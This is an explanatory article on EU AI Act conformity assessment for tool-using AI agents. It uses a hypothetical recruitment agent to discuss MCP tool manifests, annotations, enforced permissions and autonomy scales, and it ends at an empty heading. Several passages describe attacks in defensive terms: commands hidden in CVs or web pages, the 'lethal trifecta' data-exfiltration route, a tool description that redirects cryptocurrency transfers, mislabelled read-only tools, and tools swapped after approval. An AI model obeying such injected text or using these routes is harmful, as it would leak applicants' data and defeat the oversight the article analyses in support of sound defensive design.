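# Risk management and conformity assessment for AI agents: tool manifests and autonomy levels

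## What is an AI agent, and what does a conformity assessment have to show?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and acts on its surroundings through tools, such as an e-mail account, a database or a payment service. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send a rejection letter, whereas a chatbot drafts the letter for a person to send. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before a product goes on sale, that it meets its legal requirements. European law has long used it for toys, lifts and medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends it to AI systems it classes as "high-risk".

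The procedure suits agents less well than it suits a product like a lift, where the manufacturer tests more or less what the customer will get. An agent's behaviour depends on the underlying model, its instructions, the tools connected to it and how many of its actions a person must approve, and a customer may be able to change several of these in an afternoon. An assessment therefore holds only for the assessed configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory settings and approval rules that the assessor examined.

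### How an agent works, and who answers for it

Most current agents have a large language model at their centre. Software around the model supplies it with a goal, instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, for example to read a file or send an e-mail. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool with the values in the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. Because every request passes through this software, a developer can program it to refuse some requests and hold others until a person approves them. The automation boundary is the line between what the agent may do alone and what needs approval.

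EU law does not define an AI agent. According to the European Commission's help-site answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, there is broad agreement that an agent receives input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. Some people use "agentic AI" only for arrangements of several agents, but usage has not settled. The Commission's position is that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) are enough to cover them.

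The Act's wording supports this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which reproduces the amended definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A request to send an e-mail is such an output. The definition sets no scale of autonomy, so an agent that stops for permission at every step and an agent that runs unattended overnight are both AI systems. The Commission also describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage", and its AI Office has invited tenders for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. Given that caveat, the Commission's help-desk answer is a good guide to how officials read the law today but a weak basis for predicting how they will read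 it in 2028.

A party's responsibilities under the Act depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an employer that builds an agent for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer.

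The provider also sets the intended purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. It must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 3 expressly includes other AI systems among these, which matters more for agents than for most software because an agent's mailbox may fill with messages written by other agents.

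### A recruitment agent

A hypothetical but ordinary example is an agent that a software company sells to employers for filling vacancies. It has four tools, for reading applications, searching the web, booking interviews and sending e-mail. The employer enters a job description and the number of interview slots. The agent reads the applications, looks up details such as a former employer or a professional qualification, ranks the applicants and proposes a shortlist. In the configuration the company assesses, the agent reads and searches on its own, but a recruiter has to approve the shortlist and the messages before it books an interview or sends anything. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

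The tools carry different risks. Reading and searching change nothing outside the agent, but they bring in text that strangers wrote, which reaches the model alongside the employer's instructions. A recruiter can cancel an interview booked by mistake, but nobody can reliably recall an e-mail that told the wrong person about someone else's application.

### From hazard to residual risk

Safety engineers divide the path to harm into stages. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. Harm is the resulting injury or violation of someone's rights.

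The hazard in an electric kettle is a litre and a half of boiling water, which hurts nobody in an empty kitchen. A hazardous situation arises when the cord hangs over the edge of the worktop and a toddler stands underneath. The harm is the scald if the toddler pulls the cord. Separating these stages helps the manufacturer see where a control can work. A shorter cord makes the hazardous situation rarer and a locking lid reduces how much water escapes, but the hazard remains because the kettle has to boil water.

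Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the Act gives no formula for combining them. Suppose, with made-up figures, that kettles with a long cord scald one child a year for every 100,000 kettles in use, and that a short cord cuts this to one for every million. The scald is just as severe but a tenth as likely. The remaining risk is called the residual risk, and the manufacturer has to judge whether it is acceptable and be able to defend that judgement.

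The same chain applies to the recruitment agent, although the harm is less visible. The hazard might be the model's tendency to give lower scores to applicants with career gaps. The hazardous situation arises when people who took parental leave apply to an employer whose recruiter approves shortlists without opening the other files. The harm is discrimination, because qualified applicants, most of them probably women, lose an interview for a reason that the law forbids. The recruiter's approval is a control, like the short cord, but its effect on the probability of harm depends on how carefully the recruiter reads, which varies between employers and over the working week. The provider of a new agent also has few or no accident records, whereas a kettle maker can consult decades of them. Each added tool introduces more hazards. With an e-mail tool, for example, the agent could send an applicant's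 medical details to a stranger.

### Which systems are high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the AI Act, and many agents will never need one. A system is high-risk either because of its connection to a product covered by Annex I or because of a use listed in Annex III.

Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example.

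Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. It excludes from "safety component" any system that serves only for convenience, performance optimisation, quality control or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An agent that runs the safety functions of a factory robot will therefore meet these requirements through machinery law.

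Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates, which is all the recruitment agent does. The Commission's overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

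Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only finds free interview slots might qualify. The recruitment agent does not, because it evaluates people using their personal data, and a system that profiles people in this way is always high-risk.

Neither route depends on how many tools an agent has or how much it does without approval. A recruitment agent with four tools falls into the same class as one with forty, and so does a ranking program that cannot act. Tools and autonomy matter later, when the provider has to show that the system meets the requirements. The Annex III route is harder to apply to agents sold for any purpose, because it assumes that someone has stated a use.

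### What the provider has to demonstrate

The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. The substantive requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. None of these articles mentions agents or tool calls, so the right-hand column below applies the law to the example.

| Article | Requirement | For the recruitment agent |
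|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management system that runs through the whole life cycle | An analysis of how ranking, searching, booking and e-mailing could harm applicants, with controls and tests |
| 10 | Suitable data for training, validation and testing | Test applications that resemble the real applicants, and checks for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation, complete before market placement | A description of the model, instructions, tools and approval rules, with test results |
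| 12 | Automatic recording of events | Logs of tool calls, their results and the recruiter's approvals |
| 13 | Information that lets deployers understand and use the system properly | Instructions on the limits of the ranking and on which actions need approval |
| 14 | Effective human oversight | A recruiter who can understand a proposal, reject it and stop the agent |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Known error rates, and resistance to commands that someone has hidden in a CV or web page |

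The requirements are broad on purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify what share of good applicants a recruitment agent may wrongly reject. Article 9 allows some risk to remain if the provider can judge it acceptable, so an agent that passes the assessment could still harm an applicant. A successful assessment supports only the claim that, for a specific intended purpose and configuration, the provider has found the risks, reduced them, tested the result and documented the work to the standard the law requires.

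### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of the recruitment agent carries out the conformity assessment alone. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, with no outside body, for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover everything on the list except biometrics.

Internal control consists of three checks by the provider, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and corrections) complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It also verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

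If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software. The provider uses the marking to indicate that the system conforms to the Act's requirements and to any other EU law that calls for the marking. The "CE" an employer sees on the recruitment agent is the software company's own legally binding statement, and no authority has necessarily examined the file behind it. Authorities can examine the file later and the provider can be fined if the statement is wrong, so the marking carries some weight, but it is not the same evidence as an independent test.

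Biometric systems can face a stricter procedure under Annex VII, in which a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider may choose internal control instead only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can tell which procedure was used.

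AI systems in Annex I products follow the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, they can do so for a high-risk AI system only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

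The amendment does mention agents by name in the new Annex XIV, a list of codes that specify which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers systems based on emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But code AIH 0301 covers generative systems built on general-purpose models, and according to the Commission's answer on agents, most agents contain such a model. On a literal reading, both codes could therefore apply to the same product. This overlap matters little in practice for now, because the codes concern the competence of notified bodies and create no duties for providers, and the recruitment agent doesn't need a notified body. Still, legislators evidently thought that assessing an agent may take expertise beyond what is needed to assess a text generator.

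Self-assessment may not suit a product that can act on hundreds of applicants in an hour. Article 43 allows the Commission to move the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body procedure, in whole or in part. In deciding, the Commission has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take on the work.

### What a harmonised standard adds

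A harmonised standard is a European standard, written at the European Commission's request, that gives engineers agreed methods for meeting broad legal requirements. According to the Commission's request to the standards bodies, a system that conforms to a standard the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, so far as the standard covers them. Providers can choose to prove compliance in another way. Authorities can still challenge a provider who followed the standard, but they then have to show what is wrong.

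The standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the two European bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note current to 21 October 2026, records that the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025.

One standard is now available, EN 18286, which sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Its legal benefit began on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it in the Official Journal took effect, which is why some accounts give October as the publication date.

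EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which is not among the requirements in the table above. A provider can therefore follow a cited standard for how it organises its work, but has none yet for risk management, logging, human oversight or robustness. The European Parliament's note lists all the remaining standards as still in development in October 2026. One of these, prEN 18228, covers risk management. Its draft describes a process and, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

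The lack of standards affects providers unequally. If it persists, and the Commission adopts no common specifications in their place, a maker of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body for outside assessment. The maker of the recruitment agent will still assess its own system, but without agreed standards to assess it against.

The way the standards are developed has also become contentious. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how open the standards bodies' work is. Her concern has some merit, because a presumption of conformity gives legal effect to documents that private organisations draft largely in committee.

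### When the rules begin to apply

No provider has to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I. According to its recitals, the rules were delayed because standards and guidance were late and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce them.

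Other parts of the Act already apply to agents. The prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025. Transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content have applied since 2 August 2026, and may well cover an agent that corresponds with job applicants.

The new dates also create an exemption for products that reach the market early. If the software company puts its recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that agent only if the company significantly changes its design after that date. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The recitals explain that the exemption covers individual units of the same "type and model", so one lawful sale before the deadline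 covers later units with an unchanged design. This is easy to apply to a boxed scanner but much less clear for an online agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. A provider who relies on the exemption will need records showing that the design has stayed the same.

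## What does a tool manifest say, and can an assessor rely on it?

A tool manifest lists an agent's tools and describes what each one does, what input it accepts and what it may read or change. An assessor needs this list because the tools are part of the assessed configuration. The term has no legal meaning, but making the list matters for compliance. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that a provider's most basic task is to draw up a complete inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, where it sends data, which systems it connects to and whom it affects.

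The provider can usually start this inventory from an existing list, because an agent needs a list of its tools to work. But developers write that list to help a model pick the right tool, and most of it is their own unchecked description of their software.

### How an agent learns what tools it has

Many agents get their list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. By early 2026 developers had registered more than 177,000 MCP tools, according to Acharya and Gupta's *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that connects to the server. The recruitment agent might use one server for its mailbox and another for the interview calendar.

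The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. The client passes these definitions to the model along with the user's task, then forwards the model's requests to the server, which runs the tools. The model never receives a tool's code.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that covers this exchange, lists the parts of a tool definition. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the values the tool accepts. For example, the schema for an e-mail tool would require a recipient's address, given as text. A developer can also add a display title, an output schema and annotations, which are labels for properties such as "read-only".

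Under the protocol, the list of tools may change over time and may depend on the credentials the client presents. A server should notify clients that have asked to hear of changes, but the specification does not strictly require it to. An assessor who saves a copy in March therefore has a record only of what the server returned for one set of credentials at that time.

Tool names can also mislead, because they only have to be unique within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool named "search", so a log that records only the tool's name may not show which one the agent used. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version helps a little with record-keeping because, according to the release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the identity of the client that sent it.

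### The four annotations and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol has had four yes-or-no annotations since March 2025. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers explain what each one means and what a client should assume if it is missing.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its surroundings | False |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, where other tools only add | True |
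| Idempotent | The client can safely repeat a call with the same values | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or content, such as the open web | True |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may delete things, do damage if called twice and bring in text from strangers. The maintainers write that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

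Clients mostly use the annotations to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. A label in a tool's definition can therefore change which actions run without human confirmation, even though the person who wrote the label may work for neither the provider nor the deployer.

The server's operator writes the annotations, and nothing in the protocol checks them. An operator could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would allow the deletion. The specification therefore tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, states that clients should "never" base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted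 servers.

The protocol's designers disagreed about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The group compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers, most clients now treat a server as trusted simply because someone installed it.

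An assessor needs to know who wrote or runs a server, because installation alone doesn't show that its annotations are reliable. If the software company wrote its own mail server, it can check the annotations against the code and take responsibility for them. If it connected a server that someone else runs, the annotations are that operator's claims and need separate evidence.

Even accurate annotations describe one tool at a time, but risk often comes from a combination of tools. The maintainers cite the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Someone who plants a command in the untrusted content may get the agent to send out the private data. The recruitment agent meets all three conditions with four ordinary tools, since it reads applications, which are private and written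 by strangers, and can send e-mail. An assessor who approved the four entries one by one would miss this risk.

### What publishers declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how publishers use the annotations. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public directory that then listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded the roughly half that offered no remote connection and requested tool lists from the other 9,234 without logging in. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers ran none of them, so the census covers what publishers declare, not how the tools behave.

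Although 74.0% of the tools carry at least one annotation, that share overstates how diligent publishers generally are. One publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four annotations on every one of them, apparently from a template. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%.

The destructive label is the one most relevant to risk. Publishers set it to true or false on 65.8% of tools, but most of these tools are also marked read-only, which already implies that they cannot destroy anything. The destructive label adds information on only 12.9% of tools, and only 3.1% of tools are marked destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures (to 11.7% and 3.2%), so its template does not explain them.

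The share of tools labelled destructive, about 3%, is not a reliable estimate of how many are destructive. Another 26.0% have no annotations, and a client that follows the defaults has to treat them all as potentially destructive. The census also leaves out servers that run on the user's own computer and more than 4,000 that failed to connect, and their publishers may label tools differently. Still, an assessor who finds "destructive: false" in a manifest has little reason to assume that anyone considered whether the tool is destructive.

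Trofimov and Novikov also looked at what the annotations cannot express. Suppose the recruitment agent sends an interview invitation and the connection fails before the mail server confirms it. The agent cannot tell whether the message went out. If it tries again, the applicant may get two invitations, and if it doesn't, the applicant may get none. An idempotent label would mark a repeat as safe, but no annotation lets the client check whether the first attempt succeeded.

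The standard annotations also cannot state whether or how someone can undo an action. In one of the researchers' examples, a job offer letter goes out while approval is still pending, and the employer then denies the approval. A tool that could hold the letter until the decision would prevent this, but its developer would have to explain that feature in the description because the standard annotations have no place for it.

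### Whether descriptions match the code

The description matters more than the annotations in one respect, because the model uses it to choose a tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model can see of a tool (its name, input schema and description) with what the code does. It counts a tool as inconsistent if its described functions differ from its actual functions, or if running it has effects that the description leaves out. Describing an effect that never occurs does not make a tool inconsistent under this definition.

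The researchers used these conditions to sort the cases they found into two types. Mismatched functionality accounts for 75.2% of cases. Its most common form is overclaiming, as when a developer describes a file search as covering local and cloud storage but the code searches only local files. The other 24.8% are undeclared side effects, as when a tool saves a file as described but also changes who may run that file.

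Some of the real mismatches between description and code would matter a great deal in an assessment. One tool for a trading platform is described as asking the user for explicit approval before it submits an order, but its code submits the order directly. Another is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. If the recruitment agent used that converter on CVs, the provider's documentation would be wrong about where applicants' data goes, even though the provider had copied the description faithfully.

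Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most widely used language for MCP servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description. The researchers checked the remaining 17,030 with a program that gathers each tool's code and passes it, with the description, to a language model. The program queries the model once on whether the code and description are consistent and once on whether they are inconsistent, then uses a further query to settle any disagreement. This procedure flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those with a description. The flagged tools appeared on 35.00% of the servers.

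The checker makes mistakes, but probably too few to undermine the result. Reviewers examined 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found eight false alarms and five misses. The misses matter more in the full set because the checker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If the samples are representative, a rough correction raises the rate among tools with descriptions from 11% to about 13%.

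The cases also cluster by server. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools make up 8.27% of the total but account for 60.30% of the cases. An assessor who finds one inconsistent description should therefore check the server's other tools more closely.

A provider with access to a tool's code can find mismatches by comparing the code with the tool's description before release and again whenever either changes. This is manageable for four tools. If another company runs the tool on its own computers, the provider may have no code to read and has to rely on tests, contract terms and limits on what the tool can reach.

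### From describing a tool to limiting it

A manifest can describe what a tool does or limit what it can do, and how far an assessor can rely on it depends on which it does. A tool will still run if its descriptive manifest is wrong, but if separate software enforces the manifest, any action beyond its limits fails.

Some manifests set rules but leave compliance to the agent. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file in which a website's owner states what visiting agents may do, for example that they may post at most ten times an hour or must get a person's confirmation before following a link. They model it on robots.txt, which site owners use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Most large search engines respect robots.txt. The proposed file should help agents that follow it avoid trouble, but nothing in it stops an agent that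 ignores it, so a provider cannot count it as a control unless the provider's own software applies the rules.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) enforces manifests for MCP servers. Each manifest lists the capabilities a server needs, chosen from a fixed vocabulary that includes reading files and making outgoing network connections. A separate program runs the server inside a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access to the computer's files or network. A person then turns each general capability into a specific permission, for one folder or one web address. Android handles apps in a similar way, and much of the vocabulary comes from Android's permissions.

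They also tested whether a language model can write these manifests from a server's code. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, deciding whether each server needed each of 17 capabilities. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of these 816 decisions, or 96.4%. This figure somewhat overstates the generator's accuracy, because most servers need only a few capabilities and even a blank manifest would have matched most of the decisions. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were identical to the human versions.

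Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were omissions. An omission in an enforced manifest is fairly safe, because the server fails when it tries to use the undeclared capability and someone notices. An omission in a descriptive manifest is worse, because the tool keeps using a capability that the assessor doesn't know about.

The researchers also sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is weaker evidence than the comparison by hand, because 74% of the developers never replied. The figure appears to be based on 17 acceptances and four rejections.

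Enforcement worked against attacks that needed forbidden access. In tests with malicious servers, the container stopped a maps tool that secretly switched to a different internet address. It did not stop a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a legitimate tool. That attack used only access that the user had granted.

The recruitment agent's e-mail tool has the same weakness. A container can restrict the mail server to one outside address, the company's mail service, but a letter to the wrong applicant also goes through that address. To stop it, the provider needs a rule about recipients, enforced by software that can identify which applicant the message concerns.

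### Why the limits belong outside the model, and what they cost

A provider could instead write its limits into the model's instructions, for example "never e-mail anyone except the applicant". This takes little effort, and a capable model will usually comply. But the model receives the instruction as text alongside CVs and web pages, and models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from commands hidden in that content. A program that checks the recipient's address before each message goes out doesn't process the CV, so no wording in the CV can influence the check.

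Security engineers call the underlying principle least privilege, which means that each component gets only the access it needs for its task. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and compare an agent to a partially trusted human delegate. They argue that developers should treat an agent as an employer treats a new member of staff, limiting its authority and planning for mistakes. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar position from the law. They argue that any standard implementing the Act's cybersecurity requirement for tool-using systems will have to address how the system's architecture manages privileges.

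Enforcing a rule outside the model also makes compliance easier to assess. A tester can give a recipient check a list of permitted and forbidden addresses and confirm that it handles each one correctly, and the result will hold as long as the code and its settings stay the same. Tests of a model's obedience yield a rate, such as 997 correct refusals in 1,000 attempts, which may change with the wording of the next CV. Both reasons make a strong case for outside enforcement, but only for rules that someone can state precisely, since a permission check cannot determine whether a rejection letter is fair.

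Bühler and colleagues found that their container added little computing time, up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second to each operation afterwards. The labour for a platform with hundreds of tools is harder to estimate, but their work allows a rough figure. The two researchers spent eight hours each on the 48 manifests, or about 20 minutes of work per server. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census offers 11 tools, so a platform with 300 tools might have around 27 servers and need about nine hours of work.

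That estimate is a minimum, because the manifests set permissions for a whole server. If one server has a tool that reads a mailbox and another that sends from it, both get the same access. Setting separate limits for each tool would require 300 sets of rules, which someone has to revise as the tools change. A person also has to consent each time to permissions that vary between runs, such as access to a new folder, and may stop reading the requests if they are constant. Chen and colleagues found that there is still little research on withdrawing permissions and on controls in live use, so a large platform has few established practices to copy.

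Checking combinations of tools takes even more work. Four tools form six pairs, which an assessor can examine one by one for problems like the lethal trifecta, but 300 tools form 44,850 pairs, not counting groups of three.

The practical solution is to give each agent few tools, even if the platform has many. MCP supports this by letting a server return only the tools that the client's credentials permit. A platform with 300 tools could issue the recruitment agent credentials for four, and the assessor would again have only six pairs of tools to consider. This works only if the deployer cannot widen the credentials after the assessment.

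### An entry for the recruitment agent's e-mail tool

In MCP's format, the definition of the e-mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "title": "Send e-mail to applicant",
  "description": "Sends an e-mail from the recruitment mailbox.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
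      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

This definition is valid and its annotations are accurate. The tool sends irrevocable rejection letters, but "false" is the correct value for "destructiveHint" because the label distinguishes changes that destroy something from changes that only add, and sending an e-mail adds a message. The protocol's maintainers advise developers to set it to false for additive operations. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would therefore send every rejection letter without asking.

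The tool's title refers to applicants, but the schema accepts any text as the recipient, so the tool could write to anyone. This makes the title weaker evidence of the tool's limits than it seems.

An assessor would need at least six additions, which might read as follows for this hypothetical tool:

| Addition | Entry for the e-mail tool |
|---|---|
| Permissions | May send from the recruitment mailbox only, to the address in the applicant's file, after a recruiter approves the message; the mail gateway enforces all three limits |
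| Data reached | The applicant's name, address and result, and anything else the model puts in the message |
| Reversibility | None after delivery; the recruiter can only send a correction |
| Owner | The software company maintains the tool; an outside mail service delivers the messages |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Hash | One value for the definition above and one for the tool's code |

The entry for data is broader than a developer might expect. The e-mail tool cannot access CVs itself, but the model can read them and copy any part into a message. The data this tool can send therefore depends on what the other three tools can read.

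A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. In practice, it changes whenever the file does, so an assessor can use it to confirm that the tool in use is the one in the documentation. This guards against an attack that Acharya and Gupta describe, in which an operator offers a harmless tool and alters it after approval. The protection is only partial for a tool on another company's server. The provider can compute a hash of the definition it receives, but the operator can change the code behind it without changing the definition.

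MCP has no standard fields for most of these additions. A provider can store them in the part of the definition that MCP reserves for custom data, but ordinary clients will not act on fields they don't recognise. In March 2026 developers had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including labels for trust and for sensitive data. MCP's interest group on annotations still lists the value of further labels as an open question.

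The AI Act does not require providers to record any of the six for each tool, though some have a partial basis in law. The technical documentation must identify the version of the system as a whole. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with outside companies that supply its tools, except for most free and open-source tools, so the provider usually has to know who owns a tool. The Act's rules on human oversight and cybersecurity give reasons to limit permissions but prescribe no format for recording them. EU data protection law requires an organisation to record the kinds of personal data it processes, by activity rather than by tool.

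Neither law mentions a reversibility grade or a hash for individual tools, so a provider could leave both out and still argue that its file is formally complete. But the provider would then find it harder to show, under Article 9, that it had properly considered the risk of an agent sending an e-mail that cannot be recalled.

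## What do autonomy levels measure, and who enforces them?

An autonomy level measures how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving. A list of tools doesn't show this. The recruitment agent's manifest shows that it can send e-mail, but the risk to applicants also depends on whether a recruiter reads a rejection letter before it goes out. The AI Act's article on human oversight refers to a system's "level of autonomy" without defining any levels, so a provider has to choose a scale or describe the system's autonomy in its own words.

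*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that some published autonomy scales grade how the agent performs tasks, some grade the agent's role and others grade the user's role. The same agent can score 2 on one scale and 4 on another, so a level in a technical file means little unless the file names the scale.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the recruitment agent.

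| Level | User's role | Division of work | The recruiter's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Reads the applications and requests a summary of one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over | Shares the pile with the agent and rewrites its notes |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks the user's advice and preferences | Explains how to weigh experience against qualifications |
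| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Accepts or rejects a finished shortlist |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read logs or switch it off | Finds out afterwards who got an interview |

The essay describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request each time. It uses this example to argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

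The scale is awkward for legal use because the "user" may be another AI agent. An agent that gets its approvals from a second agent still counts as level 4, but Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by natural persons, so approval from software would not satisfy it.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent will not exceed the level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it, although a minor change might get a quicker review.

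The AI Act gives such certificates no legal effect, and the recruitment agent's provider assesses its own product in any case. A certificate would also show only that the agent stops for approval, and an agent that needs one click before doing something harmful is hardly safer than one that needs none. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests that treat an agent as less dangerous because it fails to finish a task alone.

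### The ISO scale and the driving levels

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, grades systems by how far they can run without outside control. Its levels go from 0, where an operator fully controls the system, to 5, where the system can perform its entire mission without outside intervention. At level 3, the system performs a specific task for a sustained period while someone stands ready to take over.

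The standard uses "autonomy" only for systems beyond level 5. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes its definition of an autonomous system as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. Nannini and colleagues consider that category science fiction and treat a "fully autonomous" agent as level 5. A provider that describes its product as autonomous should therefore say which meaning it intends.

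On this scale, the recruitment agent could be either level 2, because some of its functions run automatically while the recruiter keeps control, or level 4, because it performs parts of its mission without intervention.

Both scales resemble SAE J3016, an older scale for cars from the engineering body SAE International. Its six levels, which ISO (2021) also publishes as a specification, grade how a driver and a vehicle divide the task of driving. At level 3 the car drives but the human must be ready to take over, and at level 4 the system provides its own fallback. This works for cars because driving is a single task that engineers can break into stable parts, such as steering, braking and watching the road, whereas an agent with a mailbox and a web browser has no fixed task to divide.

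### Capability, permission and severity

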